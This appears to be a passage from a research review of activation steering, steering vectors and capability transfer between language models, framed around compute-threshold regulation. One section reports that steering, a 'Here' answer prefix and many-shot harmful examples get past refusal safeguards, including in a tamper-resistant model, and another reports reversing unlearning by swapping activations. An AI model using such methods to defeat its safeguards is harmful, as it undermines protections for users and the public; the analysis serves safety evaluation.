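Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, come close to showing this directly. They used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, which recombine directions already present in the matrices of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when they trained all 7.6 billion parameters. Their headline result is a rise from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but their main table, which takes its baselines from another group, lists the untrained model at 88.2%. The size of the gain evidently depends a lot on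 how the untrained model is scored. They edited weights and tested only mathematics, but 208 bits would carry the same amount of information in an activation edit. One explanation they suggest is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

In an even smaller example, Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the unedited model's prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Choosing that token from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 takes about 17 bits.

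The capacity bound has two weaknesses, even for fixed vectors. First, some dangerous information is short. A vector that can hold a page of text can also hold a missing temperature or a short list of ingredients, although anyone who has that text could also paste it into the prompt. Second, the bound applies to each vector separately. Software that chose among 100,000 stored vectors could draw on a gigabyte of data, but its operator would then have more or less built a second model.

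The bound does not apply to a live donor, because a live donor computes a new vector for each token. Over a 1,000-token answer, it can send 82 million bits through a single layer. It draws on its own billions of parameters but needs to send only what is relevant to the question.

Adila and colleagues use an idealised edit that shows how far this can go. For each input, they take the activation of a fine-tuned model and subtract that of the base model:

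δh = h_fine-tuned − h_base

Adding δh to the base model's activation gives exactly the fine-tuned model's activation. If the two models have the same unembedding matrix and the edit comes after the last layer, the base model will give the fine-tuned model's answer word for word. In theory, then, a live donor can transfer any capability it has. But in this extreme case, the donor computes the answer and the recipient only converts it to text.

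### Concepts as directions

A few bits can select an ability only if adding a vector can switch that ability on. The usual reason to expect this is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space. If v is the direction for "formal tone", the amount of formality in an activation h is the dot product v·h. Adding a·v raises this amount by a times the squared length of v and doesn't affect concepts whose directions are at right angles to v.

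Something like this must be roughly true for many concepts, or subtracting averages would not produce useful vectors. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), earlier work by Marks and Tegmark showed that the difference between two classes' average activations captures a direction with a causal effect.

The evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis is mostly indirect. Xu and colleagues found that a model's preference for a concept rises linearly with the strength of the edit only while the edit is small, then levels off. The model produces coherent, relevant text most reliably near zero strength, and gets worse as the strength increases in either direction. They suggest this happens because training concentrates activations in a limited region, and later layers handle points outside that region badly. Weight edits showed the same pattern, which fits the equivalence above.

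*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for style traits. Vectors taken from prompts that asked for a style worked much less well when the model had to summarise a text or write an email. Combining more vectors, up to four at a time, also made results worse. If "formal" were one fixed direction, the task should not matter so much. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the directions exist but the extraction method finds them imprecisely.

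For reasoning, Sinii and colleagues have evidence that is harder to dismiss. Vectors trained at different layers gave similar gains but seem to work by different mechanisms, rather than all pushing in a single "reasoning" direction. When the shift from an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained for that layer.

Balasubramanian and colleagues extend the hypothesis from concepts to whole capabilities. They propose that capabilities are also directions, and that a linear map can carry them between models. They present this as a working hypothesis that their results support but don't prove. It seems like a considerable stretch if taken literally. Solving an equation takes many layers and many tokens, and it is hard to see how a single direction could contain that whole process. A direction could still trigger the process, but the process would then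 have to be in the model already.

### Latent or absent?

Much therefore depends on whether a capability is latent or absent, and Balasubramanian and colleagues try to make this precise. They define a capability as a measurable behaviour with a metric m. It is present in a model M if the average score over questions q and prompts p reaches a threshold,

average of m(M; q, p) ≥ τ

and stays significantly above it when someone rewords the questions or prompts slightly. They then compare the base model M with its post-trained version M*:

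Δ = average of [m(M*; q, p) − m(M; q, p)]

If Δ is no larger than a small number ε, the capability is "atomic", meaning that post-training added almost nothing to it. Otherwise it is "non-atomic".

"Latent" and "absent" are defined only in a sentence, not in either formula. A latent capability is one that steering or prompting can elicit, and an absent one requires explicit training. The claim that steering brings out only latent capabilities is therefore true by definition. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* has a similar problem, because its conclusion about latent skills rests on the "working assumption" that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains.

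Balasubramanian and colleagues admit that their definitions are "functionally incomplete". They count step-by-step reasoning as a simple capability, yet it was difficult to transfer fully within the Gemma 2 family, while complex mathematical reasoning transferred within Qwen3. They suggest basing a better definition on how well one can isolate a capability inside the model, and leave this to future research.

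The distinction is awkward to apply to a model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts. Its average score is 0.001, so by the formal definition the model lacks the capability. But someone who can check answers automatically has a 63% chance of getting at least one correct solution from 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance from 3,000. An edit that raised the success rate to one in two would be very valuable, and it would be natural to say that the edit brought out something latent.

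That reading also has a problem. If the answer is a number from 0 to 999, blind guessing also succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. And softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every possible text, including the cure for every disease, has some tiny chance of appearing. If one success in any number of attempts were enough, every capability would count as latent. A task with ten steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, would succeed once in 10^30 attempts, which in practice is never. "Latent" has to mean that the success rate is well above chance and that a realistic number of attempts would reveal it, so it is a matter of degree.

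A missing fact is a clearer case. Suppose a model can do every calculation in a dosing problem but has never encountered the drug's half-life. A vector computed from the model's own activations can't supply the number, except by luck, but the model can solve the problem if a prompt states the half-life. Under a definition that counts anything prompting can elicit, the capability would therefore count as latent, which seems wrong because the prompt supplied the missing fact. If prompts and edits may draw only on information already in the model, the capability is absent.

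An edit from outside could still provide the fact. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so capacity is no obstacle, and the edit could come from a donor that has learned the half-life. A vector trained by reinforcement learning could also slowly acquire it. Morris and colleagues, in the paper on 13 parameters, point out that all the useful information in this kind of training comes from the rewards, which carry at most one bit per attempt when an answer is simply right or wrong. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each attempt provides about 0.011 bits on average, so 2,000 attempts provide about 23 bits. That is enough to learn a number by trial and error but far too little to learn a textbook.

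The hardest case involves two steps that the model can perform but has never performed in a particular order. For example, the model may be able to do A and then B, while the task requires B and then A. If the procedure for A is in layers 10 to 15 and the procedure for B is in layers 20 to 25, the model cannot do B first within a single forward pass, because the layers always run in the same sequence and adding a vector does not change it. But if the model writes down the result of B, the next pass starts again from the first layer, and A can use that result. A vector that only makes the model write out its working could therefore produce a combination that nobody had seen from it before.

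Whether to call that combination latent is partly a matter of taste, since the parts already existed and only their order was new. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that non-atomic capabilities may be combinations of simpler ones. For judging risk, the label matters less than the fact that the unedited model would practically never have done this.

### States that no prompt produces

If a fixed vector mostly selects among things the model can already do, a sufficiently good prompt might select the same things, but it would almost surely not reproduce the same internal states. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this limit on prompts in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space, and the function from prompts to activations almost surely never reaches the points where steered activations lie.

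The intuition is that there are only finitely many prompts, because the vocabulary and the prompt length are both finite. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token, so these activations are isolated points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. If someone shifts one of the points by a vector, the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero.

A steering vector is not random, however, since it comes from the model's own activations, so the proof has to do more:

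1. Take a steered activation and the ordinary activation from some other prompt, and let g be the squared distance between them. A match means that g = 0.
2. With common smooth functions such as GELU in the feed-forward blocks, g is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.
3. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which g is not zero, and this settles the matter for randomly drawn weights.
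4. An earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that ordinary training does not undo this kind of separation.

The theorem covers vectors made by subtracting averages. Another theorem shows that if a vector is designed to produce a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues checked this on three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their search procedure tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given activation. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. When they took the nearest tokens instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

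The result is limited because it concerns only exact matches. Changing an activation in its tenth decimal place would also produce a state that no prompt reaches, with no noticeable effect on the output. The proof also assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. At 16 bits, one token has 2^81,920 possible activations at one layer of the 14-billion-parameter model. There are more possible prompts than that once prompts exceed about 4,800 tokens, so counting alone can't rule out a match. The search also failed on a 4-bit model, but Mishra and colleagues leave open whether prompts can get close to steered states.

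Different internal states can lead to similar behaviour. In another experiment, the prompt included up to 64 examples of harmful answers. With 32 or more, the model often stopped refusing harmful requests, as it does under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Making the answer start with "Here" also led many models to comply. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of harmful requests normally, 92.8% with "Here", and 99.0% with steering, where an answer counted as compliance if it contained no stock refusal phrases.

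The exception in that comparison was a model that its developers had trained to resist tampering with its activations. It complied with none of the requests when prompted, with or without "Here", but with 91% of them under steering. This does not prove that prompting could never have worked, since a more skilful prompt might have succeeded. But a tester who used only the "Here" prompt would have concluded that the model refused every request.

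Mishra and colleagues conclude that if steering breaks a model's safeguards, a user who can only type prompts will not necessarily break them. That conclusion suits closed models, but the converse matters more for open-weight models. Prompts reach only some of the states a model can be in, so finding nothing dangerous with prompts is limited evidence about what someone who can edit activations will find.

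## Experiments within one model and its close relatives

In theory, a small edit can bring out an ability that a model already has but can't teach it much. How much this matters depends on how much ability stays hidden in ordinary use, and reasoning models are a good test. Developers make them by further training a base model to work through problems at length, which can raise its mathematics scores a great deal. If the base model already had most of the skills involved, editing its activations should be able to bring them out.

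Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by building a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model derived from it. They revised the study for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, with a different method and rather different numbers. The account below follows the 2026 version except where noted.

### How the hybrid works

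Venhoff and colleagues first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into types. They recorded the model's activations while it solved problems, averaged them over each sentence, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each input using only a few entries from a list. Such lists usually have many thousands of entries, but here they had at most 50, so each entry stands for a broad type of step. Another language model then named the types from examples. The ten types for the smallest reasoning model include "Algebraic Manipulation Steps", "Answer Declarations" and, because the questions covered many subjects, "Legal Findings and Conclusions".

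The second job is to train a steering vector for each type. The reasoning model wrote solutions to 9,794 questions, about half of them from a set of competition mathematics problems. The base model then read these solutions and predicted each next token. Wherever its top prediction differed from the token the reasoning model had written, that position could become a training example, labelled with the type of step. Training adjusted the vectors to make the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token. The edit has the form

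h' = h + α(h, c) · v_c

where h is the base model's activation, c is the type of step, and v_c is the vector for that type. A second small network computes the strength α from h.

With the vectors ready, the hybrid answers a question by repeating four steps:

1. The reasoning model reads the question and everything written so far.
2. The autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and identifies which type of step should come next.
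3. When it detects a reasoning step, the software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.
4. The base model writes the next token.

In one problem, the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and answered 17, which is correct. The base model alone got the problem wrong. The software steered about 12% of the tokens. The hybrid never proved that 17 was the maximum, but the benchmark only checks the final answer.

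### What the hybrid recovered

The study covers nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models belong to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a series trained by reinforcement learning. Another four are "distilled" models, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions generated by its much larger model R1. The ninth, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Further training | Tokens steered (GSM8K / MATH500) |
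|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 7.1% / 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 8.8% / 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 6.9% / 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 11.5% / 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Demonstrations | 15.8% / 12.0% |
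| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Demonstrations | 17.6% / 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | Demonstrations | 15.0% / 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Demonstrations | 23.3% / 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 28.6% / 22.7% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, considerably harder than the school problems in GSM8K. To score the hybrid, Venhoff and colleagues computed the share of the gap between the two models that it closed:

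gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap on average while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. For the four distilled models, it steered more tokens but recovered only about 11%. The 76% average covers three mathematics benchmarks, while the 11% covers only two of them. Including the third would lower the 11% to about 8%.

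A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so it mostly strengthens things the model sometimes did already. Demonstrations from a larger model can introduce facts and habits that the smaller one never had, and steering that only controls when the base model does something would not supply them. The types of steering fit this explanation. In the distilled 14-billion-parameter pair, 82% of the steering on MATH500 restated the problem and 17% added remarks about the model's own thinking, neither of which does much to solve the problem. In the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero pair, the most common type was performing calculations. But all four models trained by reinforcement learning come from one series, so something else about that series could partly explain the difference.

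### A higher figure in 2025

The 2025 version of the study reported a stronger main result. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base and QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, the hybrid raised the MATH500 score from 63.4% to 84.4%. QwQ-32B itself scored 86.4%, so the hybrid closed 91% of the gap. The distilled pairs also did much better than in the 2026 version, recovering an average of 42% of the gap across the same four pairs and two benchmarks. That average counts one case as zero because the reasoning model did worse than its base.

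A change in method probably explains part of the drop. The 2025 version tried several steering strengths at each steered position and kept the resulting token with the highest probability under the reasoning model. The reasoning model therefore helped determine the words as well as the timing. In the 2026 version, a network sets the strength using only the base model's activations, which makes it a cleaner test of what the base model can do.

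The prompts also changed, which makes the newer figure harder to interpret. The 2025 version told the base model to explain its reasoning step by step. The 2026 version gives it only the question, so that any reasoning must come from the steering. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the vectors. But the reasoning models are still told to reason step by step, so a better prompt for the base model might have closed some of the gap that the hybrid closes, without steering.

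The percentage of the gap recovered is also unstable when the gap is small. In a 2025 experiment, one distilled model scored 94.8% on GSM8K and its base scored 92.6%, a gap of 2.2 points. The hybrid gained 1.8 points over the base, which is 82% of the gap but only nine questions out of 500.

### The reasoning model has to keep running

The hybrid takes more computation than the reasoning model alone, because every token needs a forward pass through both the base model and the reasoning model. When each has 32 billion parameters, the hybrid takes about twice as much. Its output is also worse on average, so anyone who can run the hybrid would do better to run the reasoning model alone.

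The experiment is more useful for explaining what the extra training taught. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that pre-training provides most of the reasoning skills, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use them. To support this, they argued in 2025 that the hybrid's 15 vectors for different types of step were too few to determine the right words for hundreds of different problems.

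The small number of vectors doesn't rule out a leak of the final answer, because the reasoning model's activations select a vector repeatedly. Choosing one of 15 vectors takes about 3.9 bits, so in a 1,000-token response with 12% of tokens steered, the choice of vectors could carry about 470 bits. The choice of which tokens to steer could carry about 530 more. A final answer like "17" takes far fewer. It would still be strange for the answer to leak this way, since the autoencoder learned only to sort sentences into types.

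A set of control experiments from 2025 matters more for regulation. Besides the vectors for individual types, that version of the hybrid had one general vector, trained to make the base model's text resemble the reasoning model's overall. Using the best-performing pair on MATH500, Venhoff and colleagues removed one component at a time:

| Setup | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 63.4% |
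| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, plus random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% |
| General vector, plus trained vectors for randomly chosen types | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |
| Reasoning model | 86.4% |

They emphasise the drop of about seven points when the timing or the vectors are wrong, which supports their view that both matter. But the general vector alone closed 58% of the gap, and it needs no reasoning model at run time. Making it required text from the reasoning model, so it resembles a very small distillation. The 58% figure comes from the most successful pair on a single benchmark, so it may not hold elsewhere.

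### Vectors that work alone

Trained steering vectors can be made and used without a reasoning model. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector for each layer by reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. For the untrained model, one column gives the score when the software always picks the most likely token, and the other gives the score when it samples at random according to the model's probabilities, as it did for the trained models.

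| Model | Untrained, most likely token | Untrained, sampled | Trained vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 14.3 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.5 | 11.7 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors achieved 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning for Qwen and 88% for Llama when measured from the higher of the two baselines, and 97% and 96% when measured from the lower one. So with either baseline, the vectors do nearly as well as changing all the weights.

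The baseline matters much more for the size of the gain. Llama improved by 14.1 points over its sampled score, but it would have gained 9.8 of those points without training by always taking the most likely token. Much of Llama's gain apparently came from becoming less random. Qwen's improvement is harder to explain this way, since it gained 18 points even over the higher baseline.

Training a single vector at layer 16 raised Qwen's score to 40.1, achieving about 80% of full fine-tuning's gain over the higher baseline. The same procedure at layers 23 and 24 produced scores of about 21, lower than the untrained model's score with greedy decoding.

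*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* covers seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B, training steering vectors with 245,000 parameters in total raised the average score from 26.1 to 42.3, slightly above the 41.3 from training all 14.7 billion model parameters. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors raised the score from 3.9 to 9.1, about 70% of the gain from full fine-tuning, which raised it to 11.5.

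The most dramatic result, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 0.3 to 23.2, is probably the least informative. A large part of that improvement probably came from learning to put answers in a box, using a particular command, rather than from learning mathematics. The training rewards a correct answer only if it is boxed, so a model that solves a problem but doesn't box the answer gets no more reward than one that can't solve it.

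Both studies also examined which words the vectors make more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the second-to-last layer favours "calculations" over "solution", which may stop the model from finishing too early. It also favours the marks that begin a comment in Python code. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a vector near the end of the network favours "because", "therefore" and "however". This fits the idea that the vectors bring out a careful way of working that the model already had. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the analysis ignores what later layers do to the signal, and the same analysis of an early layer produced "Pelosi", "Switzerland" and assorted programming terms.

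### Training a vector is still training

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* lists the time spent copying updated parameters to the software that generates the model's attempts. For Qwen2.5-14B, the total over 314 updates is 34 seconds for vectors and 52 minutes for full fine-tuning. Training a vector takes longer than 34 seconds, because the model must also generate the attempts and the training software must process them.

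Training vectors instead of weights saves mostly memory and storage, and little computation. For every parameter and token, reinforcement learning on the weights uses roughly 2 FLOP to generate the attempt, 2 to run it through the model again for training, 2 to carry the error signal back through the layers, and 2 to work out how each weight should change. Training vectors avoids only the last of these, so it takes about 6 FLOP instead of 8.

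A compute threshold that misses the vectors would also miss a full fine-tune of the same model on the same problems. The fine-tune would take perhaps a third more computation than training the vectors, and both amounts are tiny compared with pre-training.

### Moving a vector to a relative

Sinii and colleagues tested vectors trained on one version of a model in other versions of the same model. They swapped vectors among the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, at two sizes, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0 means the recipient model performed as it does without vectors, and a score of 1 means it performed as it does with vectors trained on it directly.

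Vectors from a base model worked fairly well in its instruction-tuned version, scoring 0.94 for the small Qwen, 0.55 for the larger one and 0.74 for Llama. Vectors from the instruction-tuned version scored only 0.38, 0.36 and 0.28 in the base model. In one case, vectors from the larger math model made the instruction-tuned model of the same size perform worse, scoring −0.34, although they scored 0.74 in the base model.

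Transfer is unreliable even among close relatives, so anyone who wants to use a borrowed vector has to test it. When transfer works, the recipient model needs no training of its own. Transfer between models of different sizes or families is harder because their activations don't correspond as directly. The better results from base to instruction-tuned models suggest that later training mostly keeps the directions the base model used and adds new uses for them.

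### A direction that the base model doesn't use

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper version of this asymmetry in backtracking, where a model stops to correct an earlier step or try another approach. The study compared Llama-3.1-8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation.

The reasoning model wrote 300 solutions, and another language model marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on the same text and recorded activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack began. This was meant to capture what leads a model to change course, before words like "Wait" appear. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset from the average of these activations to get a steering vector. The two vectors were similar, with a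 cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. Adding either vector to the base model produced no backtracking. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represented something relevant, and that later training connected it to a new behaviour. They also checked that the base model's vector does not simply make "wait" and "but" more likely.

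This seems to conflict with the hybrid experiment, in which steering did produce reasoning behaviour in base models. But Ward and colleagues made their vectors by subtracting averages, while Venhoff and colleagues trained each vector until it changed what the base model wrote. Training can find a direction that works in the base model even if the averaged vector has no effect. It may also matter that Llama-3.1-8B was a difficult case for the hybrid, which in 2025 recovered only 3.5% of its gap on MATH500.

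The backtracking result suggests that finding a concept inside a model is weaker evidence of a latent ability than it seems. The base model had a direction that appears before backtracking in the reasoning model's text, but steering the base model along it did not make it backtrack. A developer who looked only at the activations might have concluded that the base model had a latent ability to backtrack that an edit could bring out.

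The study has limits, most of which Ward and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only one pair of models. The direction was also active in much of the ordinary text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, so it is at most part of the mechanism. They measured how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", which is weak evidence of whether it solved more problems.

### Passing whole activations between checkpoints

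Researchers can also transfer the entire activation instead of looking for a direction. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, did this with pairs of checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model from before and after fine-tuning. Both the donor and the recipient checkpoint process the same text. At a chosen layer l, the donor's residual stream replaces the recipient's at every token, and the recipient's remaining layers finish the calculation. This is equivalent to running the donor's layers 1 to l and then the recipient's layers from l + 1 onwards.

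Putting the original model's early layers in front of the fine-tuned model's later layers tests whether a behaviour from fine-tuning disappears, and swapping the two models' roles tests whether the behaviour can be installed.

Some behaviours took about as many layers to install as to remove. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the switch came at nearly the same depth in both directions, within about three layers. Other behaviours were much easier to remove than to install. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice had started to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The bad behaviour stopped once the original model supplied the first 10 to 17 layers, but installing it in the original model took most of the fine-tuned model's layers. Fine-tuning had also changed how often models agreed with their users' opinions. In two models, no number of fine-tuned layers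 that Sharma and Trivedi tried fully reproduced that change, and in a third it took 23.

They conclude from this that a behaviour may disappear after a swap at layer l either because the fine-tuning changed only the layers up to l or because the later layers cannot restore what the swap removed. Only a successful installation can distinguish between these two explanations.

Adding a capability requires installation, which can be the direction that takes more computation. If a donor model has to run most of its layers for every token, it does most of the computation, and its operator could run the remaining layers and use the donor directly. These experiments tested behaviours, though, and a skill such as solving equations might be easier or harder to install.

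Sharma and Trivedi also found that a model that developers had trained to forget certain knowledge again showed that knowledge on tests when it received activations from the original model. They caution that the answers may have come from the original model.

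## Experiments that carry a capability from one model to another

The hybrid reasoning model and the swapped checkpoints both combined models with a common parent, so activations meant roughly the same thing in both models. Models of different sizes usually have residual streams of different lengths. Even if the lengths matched, the 300th number in one model's stream would be unrelated to the 300th in the other's. Anyone moving a capability between such models has to translate it first.

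The experiments so far give little support to the idea that someone could take a direction from the activations of a strong, expensively trained model and use it to give that model's abilities to a cheap model far below every compute threshold. This kind of transfer should worry regulators most, but the best-known method tends to work better from small models to large ones.

### How UNLOCK moves a direction

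UNLOCK, the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, needs only forward passes. It starts with two versions of a source model, one that shows a capability and one that doesn't. These can be a post-trained model and its base model, or a single model with two different prompts. The target is a third model that doesn't show the capability. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run both source versions on the same questions, record the last token's activation at every layer, and subtract. Averaging the differences gives a direction v_S for each layer. (An alternative is the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most.)
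2. Run the weaker source version and the target on a shared set of questions, and stack their activations into two tables, X_S and X_T, with one row per question.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to each table. This finds the axes that account for most of the activations' length. Keep the top k axes of each model, V_S and V_T.
4. Find the k-by-k matrix W that best converts the source's coordinates on its axes into the target's, by minimising the squared error ‖X_S V_S W − X_T V_T‖².
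5. Translate the direction: v_T = V_T Wᵀ V_Sᵀ v_S.

UNLOCK matches layers by relative depth, so layer 20 of a 40-layer target gets its direction from layer 18 of a 36-layer source. While the target runs, the software adds the translated direction at every layer and rescales the result to the activation's original length.

Suppose both models have just two numbers in their residual streams. Three questions give the activations (2, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1) in the source, and (0, 3), (0, 9) and (1, 0) in the target. Most of the source's length lies along its first number and most of the target's along its second. With k = 1, the method therefore keeps the axis (1, 0) for the source and (0, 1) for the target. The coordinates on these axes are 2, 4 and 0 in the source and 3, 9 and 0 in the target, so the best multiplier is

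W = (2×3 + 4×9 + 0×0) / (2² + 4² + 0²) = 2.1

If the capability direction in the source is v_S = (1, 2), its coordinate on the source's axis is 1, and the translated direction is (0, 2.1). UNLOCK shrinks that direction to (0, 1) before adding it to the target's activations.

The method kept only one axis, so it dropped the second number in v_S, which was the larger one. The multiplier 2.1 also made no difference, because UNLOCK scales every direction to length 1. With k = 1, the translated direction is always the target's own main axis, and the source affects at most whether the method adds or subtracts it.

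This also happens in the real experiments. Three of the best settings listed by Balasubramanian and colleagues use k = 1. One of these raised the score of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, from 21.0% to 74.3% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. With k = 1, the source model can contribute only a plus or minus sign at each layer, so it is hard to argue that it passed on a capability. Other settings used up to 1,024 axes, which let the source model contribute much more.

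### A direction that works like a prompt

In the simpler experiments, the two source versions were the same model given two different prompts. The direct prompt asked for the solution with the answer at the end, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning. Balasubramanian and colleagues took the difference between the model's activations under the two prompts, translated it for a target model, and added it to the target's activations while giving the target only the direct prompt. The table gives percentage scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

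| Target | Source | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with UNLOCK | Step-by-step prompt, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |

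A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the score more than UNLOCK did, even though UNLOCK raised it from 9.2% to 56.0%. The prompt did better in every row except one. On the harder MATH benchmark, UNLOCK scored slightly higher than the prompt for both Qwen1.5 models, with 20.1% against 17.9% and 31.2% against 26.8%.

The Gemma results show most clearly that the larger model already had the ability. With a direction taken from Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B solved 60.1% of the problems. The smaller model could not have supplied the arithmetic, because it solved only 13.3% itself, even with the step-by-step prompt. When the transfer ran from the larger model to the smaller, Gemma-2-2B gained only 1.6 points on average over three benchmarks, about as little as it gained from the prompt.

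Transfer between model families worked about as well as transfer within them. With a direction from Qwen1.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B reached 60.5%, still below the 66.6% from prompting.

### Mathematics beyond the prompt

The second set of experiments is a better test because every model received the step-by-step prompt, so any gain was beyond what prompting alone achieved. Balasubramanian and colleagues computed the direction from the difference between a base model and its post-trained version, using either at most 32 questions from the benchmark itself or a larger set of other mathematics problems. These are the scores on AGIEval Math, in percent.

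| Target (base model) | Source | No edit | Few questions, same benchmark | Many questions, other dataset | Target's own post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 52.3 | 58.9 | 49.5 | 75.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Ministral-3-3B | 50.7 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 70.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Ministral-3-8B | 46.9 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 68.7 |
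| Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-4B | 33.1 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 76.7 |

The main result is in the first row, where the 14B model, edited without any training, scored 71.3% and the developer's post-trained version scored 67.8%. But 67.8% is oddly low, since the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6%. The experiments left out the chat formatting that post-trained models are trained to use, which may have lowered some of their scores. Making the direction also requires the post-trained 4B model, and anyone who has that model can use it instead. It scored higher than the edited 14B model on three of the four benchmarks, with less than a third of the parameters.

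The best way to compute the direction varied between models too. The version that took the 14B model to 71.3% lowered the 4B model's score from 52.3% to 49.5%. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the method label-free. Computing the direction needs no labels, but they chose the strength, the number of axes and the number of questions by testing on a development set, which requires questions with known answers.

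For Gemma-3-12B, the edit closed only about 6% of the gap to the post-trained version, averaged over four benchmarks. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK brings out capabilities the target already has and does not add new ones. Consistent with this, the edited models' answers converged on a few openings, such as "To solve the", much as the trained vector mainly made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "To". The edited models also repeated themselves less in wrong answers, and some of the smaller ones followed the required answer format more reliably.

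### Why small to large works better

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that larger models contain the mechanisms of smaller ones and others too, so a direction from a small model activates something in a large one, but the reverse may not be true. This is plausible, but most of their comparisons between small-to-large and large-to-small transfer also use different recipient models. Larger models respond more to ordinary step-by-step prompts, so they might gain more from any direction.

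OLMo-2-7B allows a cleaner comparison because it received directions from both a smaller and a larger model. The smaller model's direction did far better on GSM8K, but the two were within about a point on the other two benchmarks. Exceptions include the Qwen2.5 pair. The 1.5B model rose from 11.1% to 59.7% on GSM8K with a direction from the 7B model, while the 7B model gained almost nothing from the 1.5B model's direction because it already reasoned step by step when given the direct prompt.

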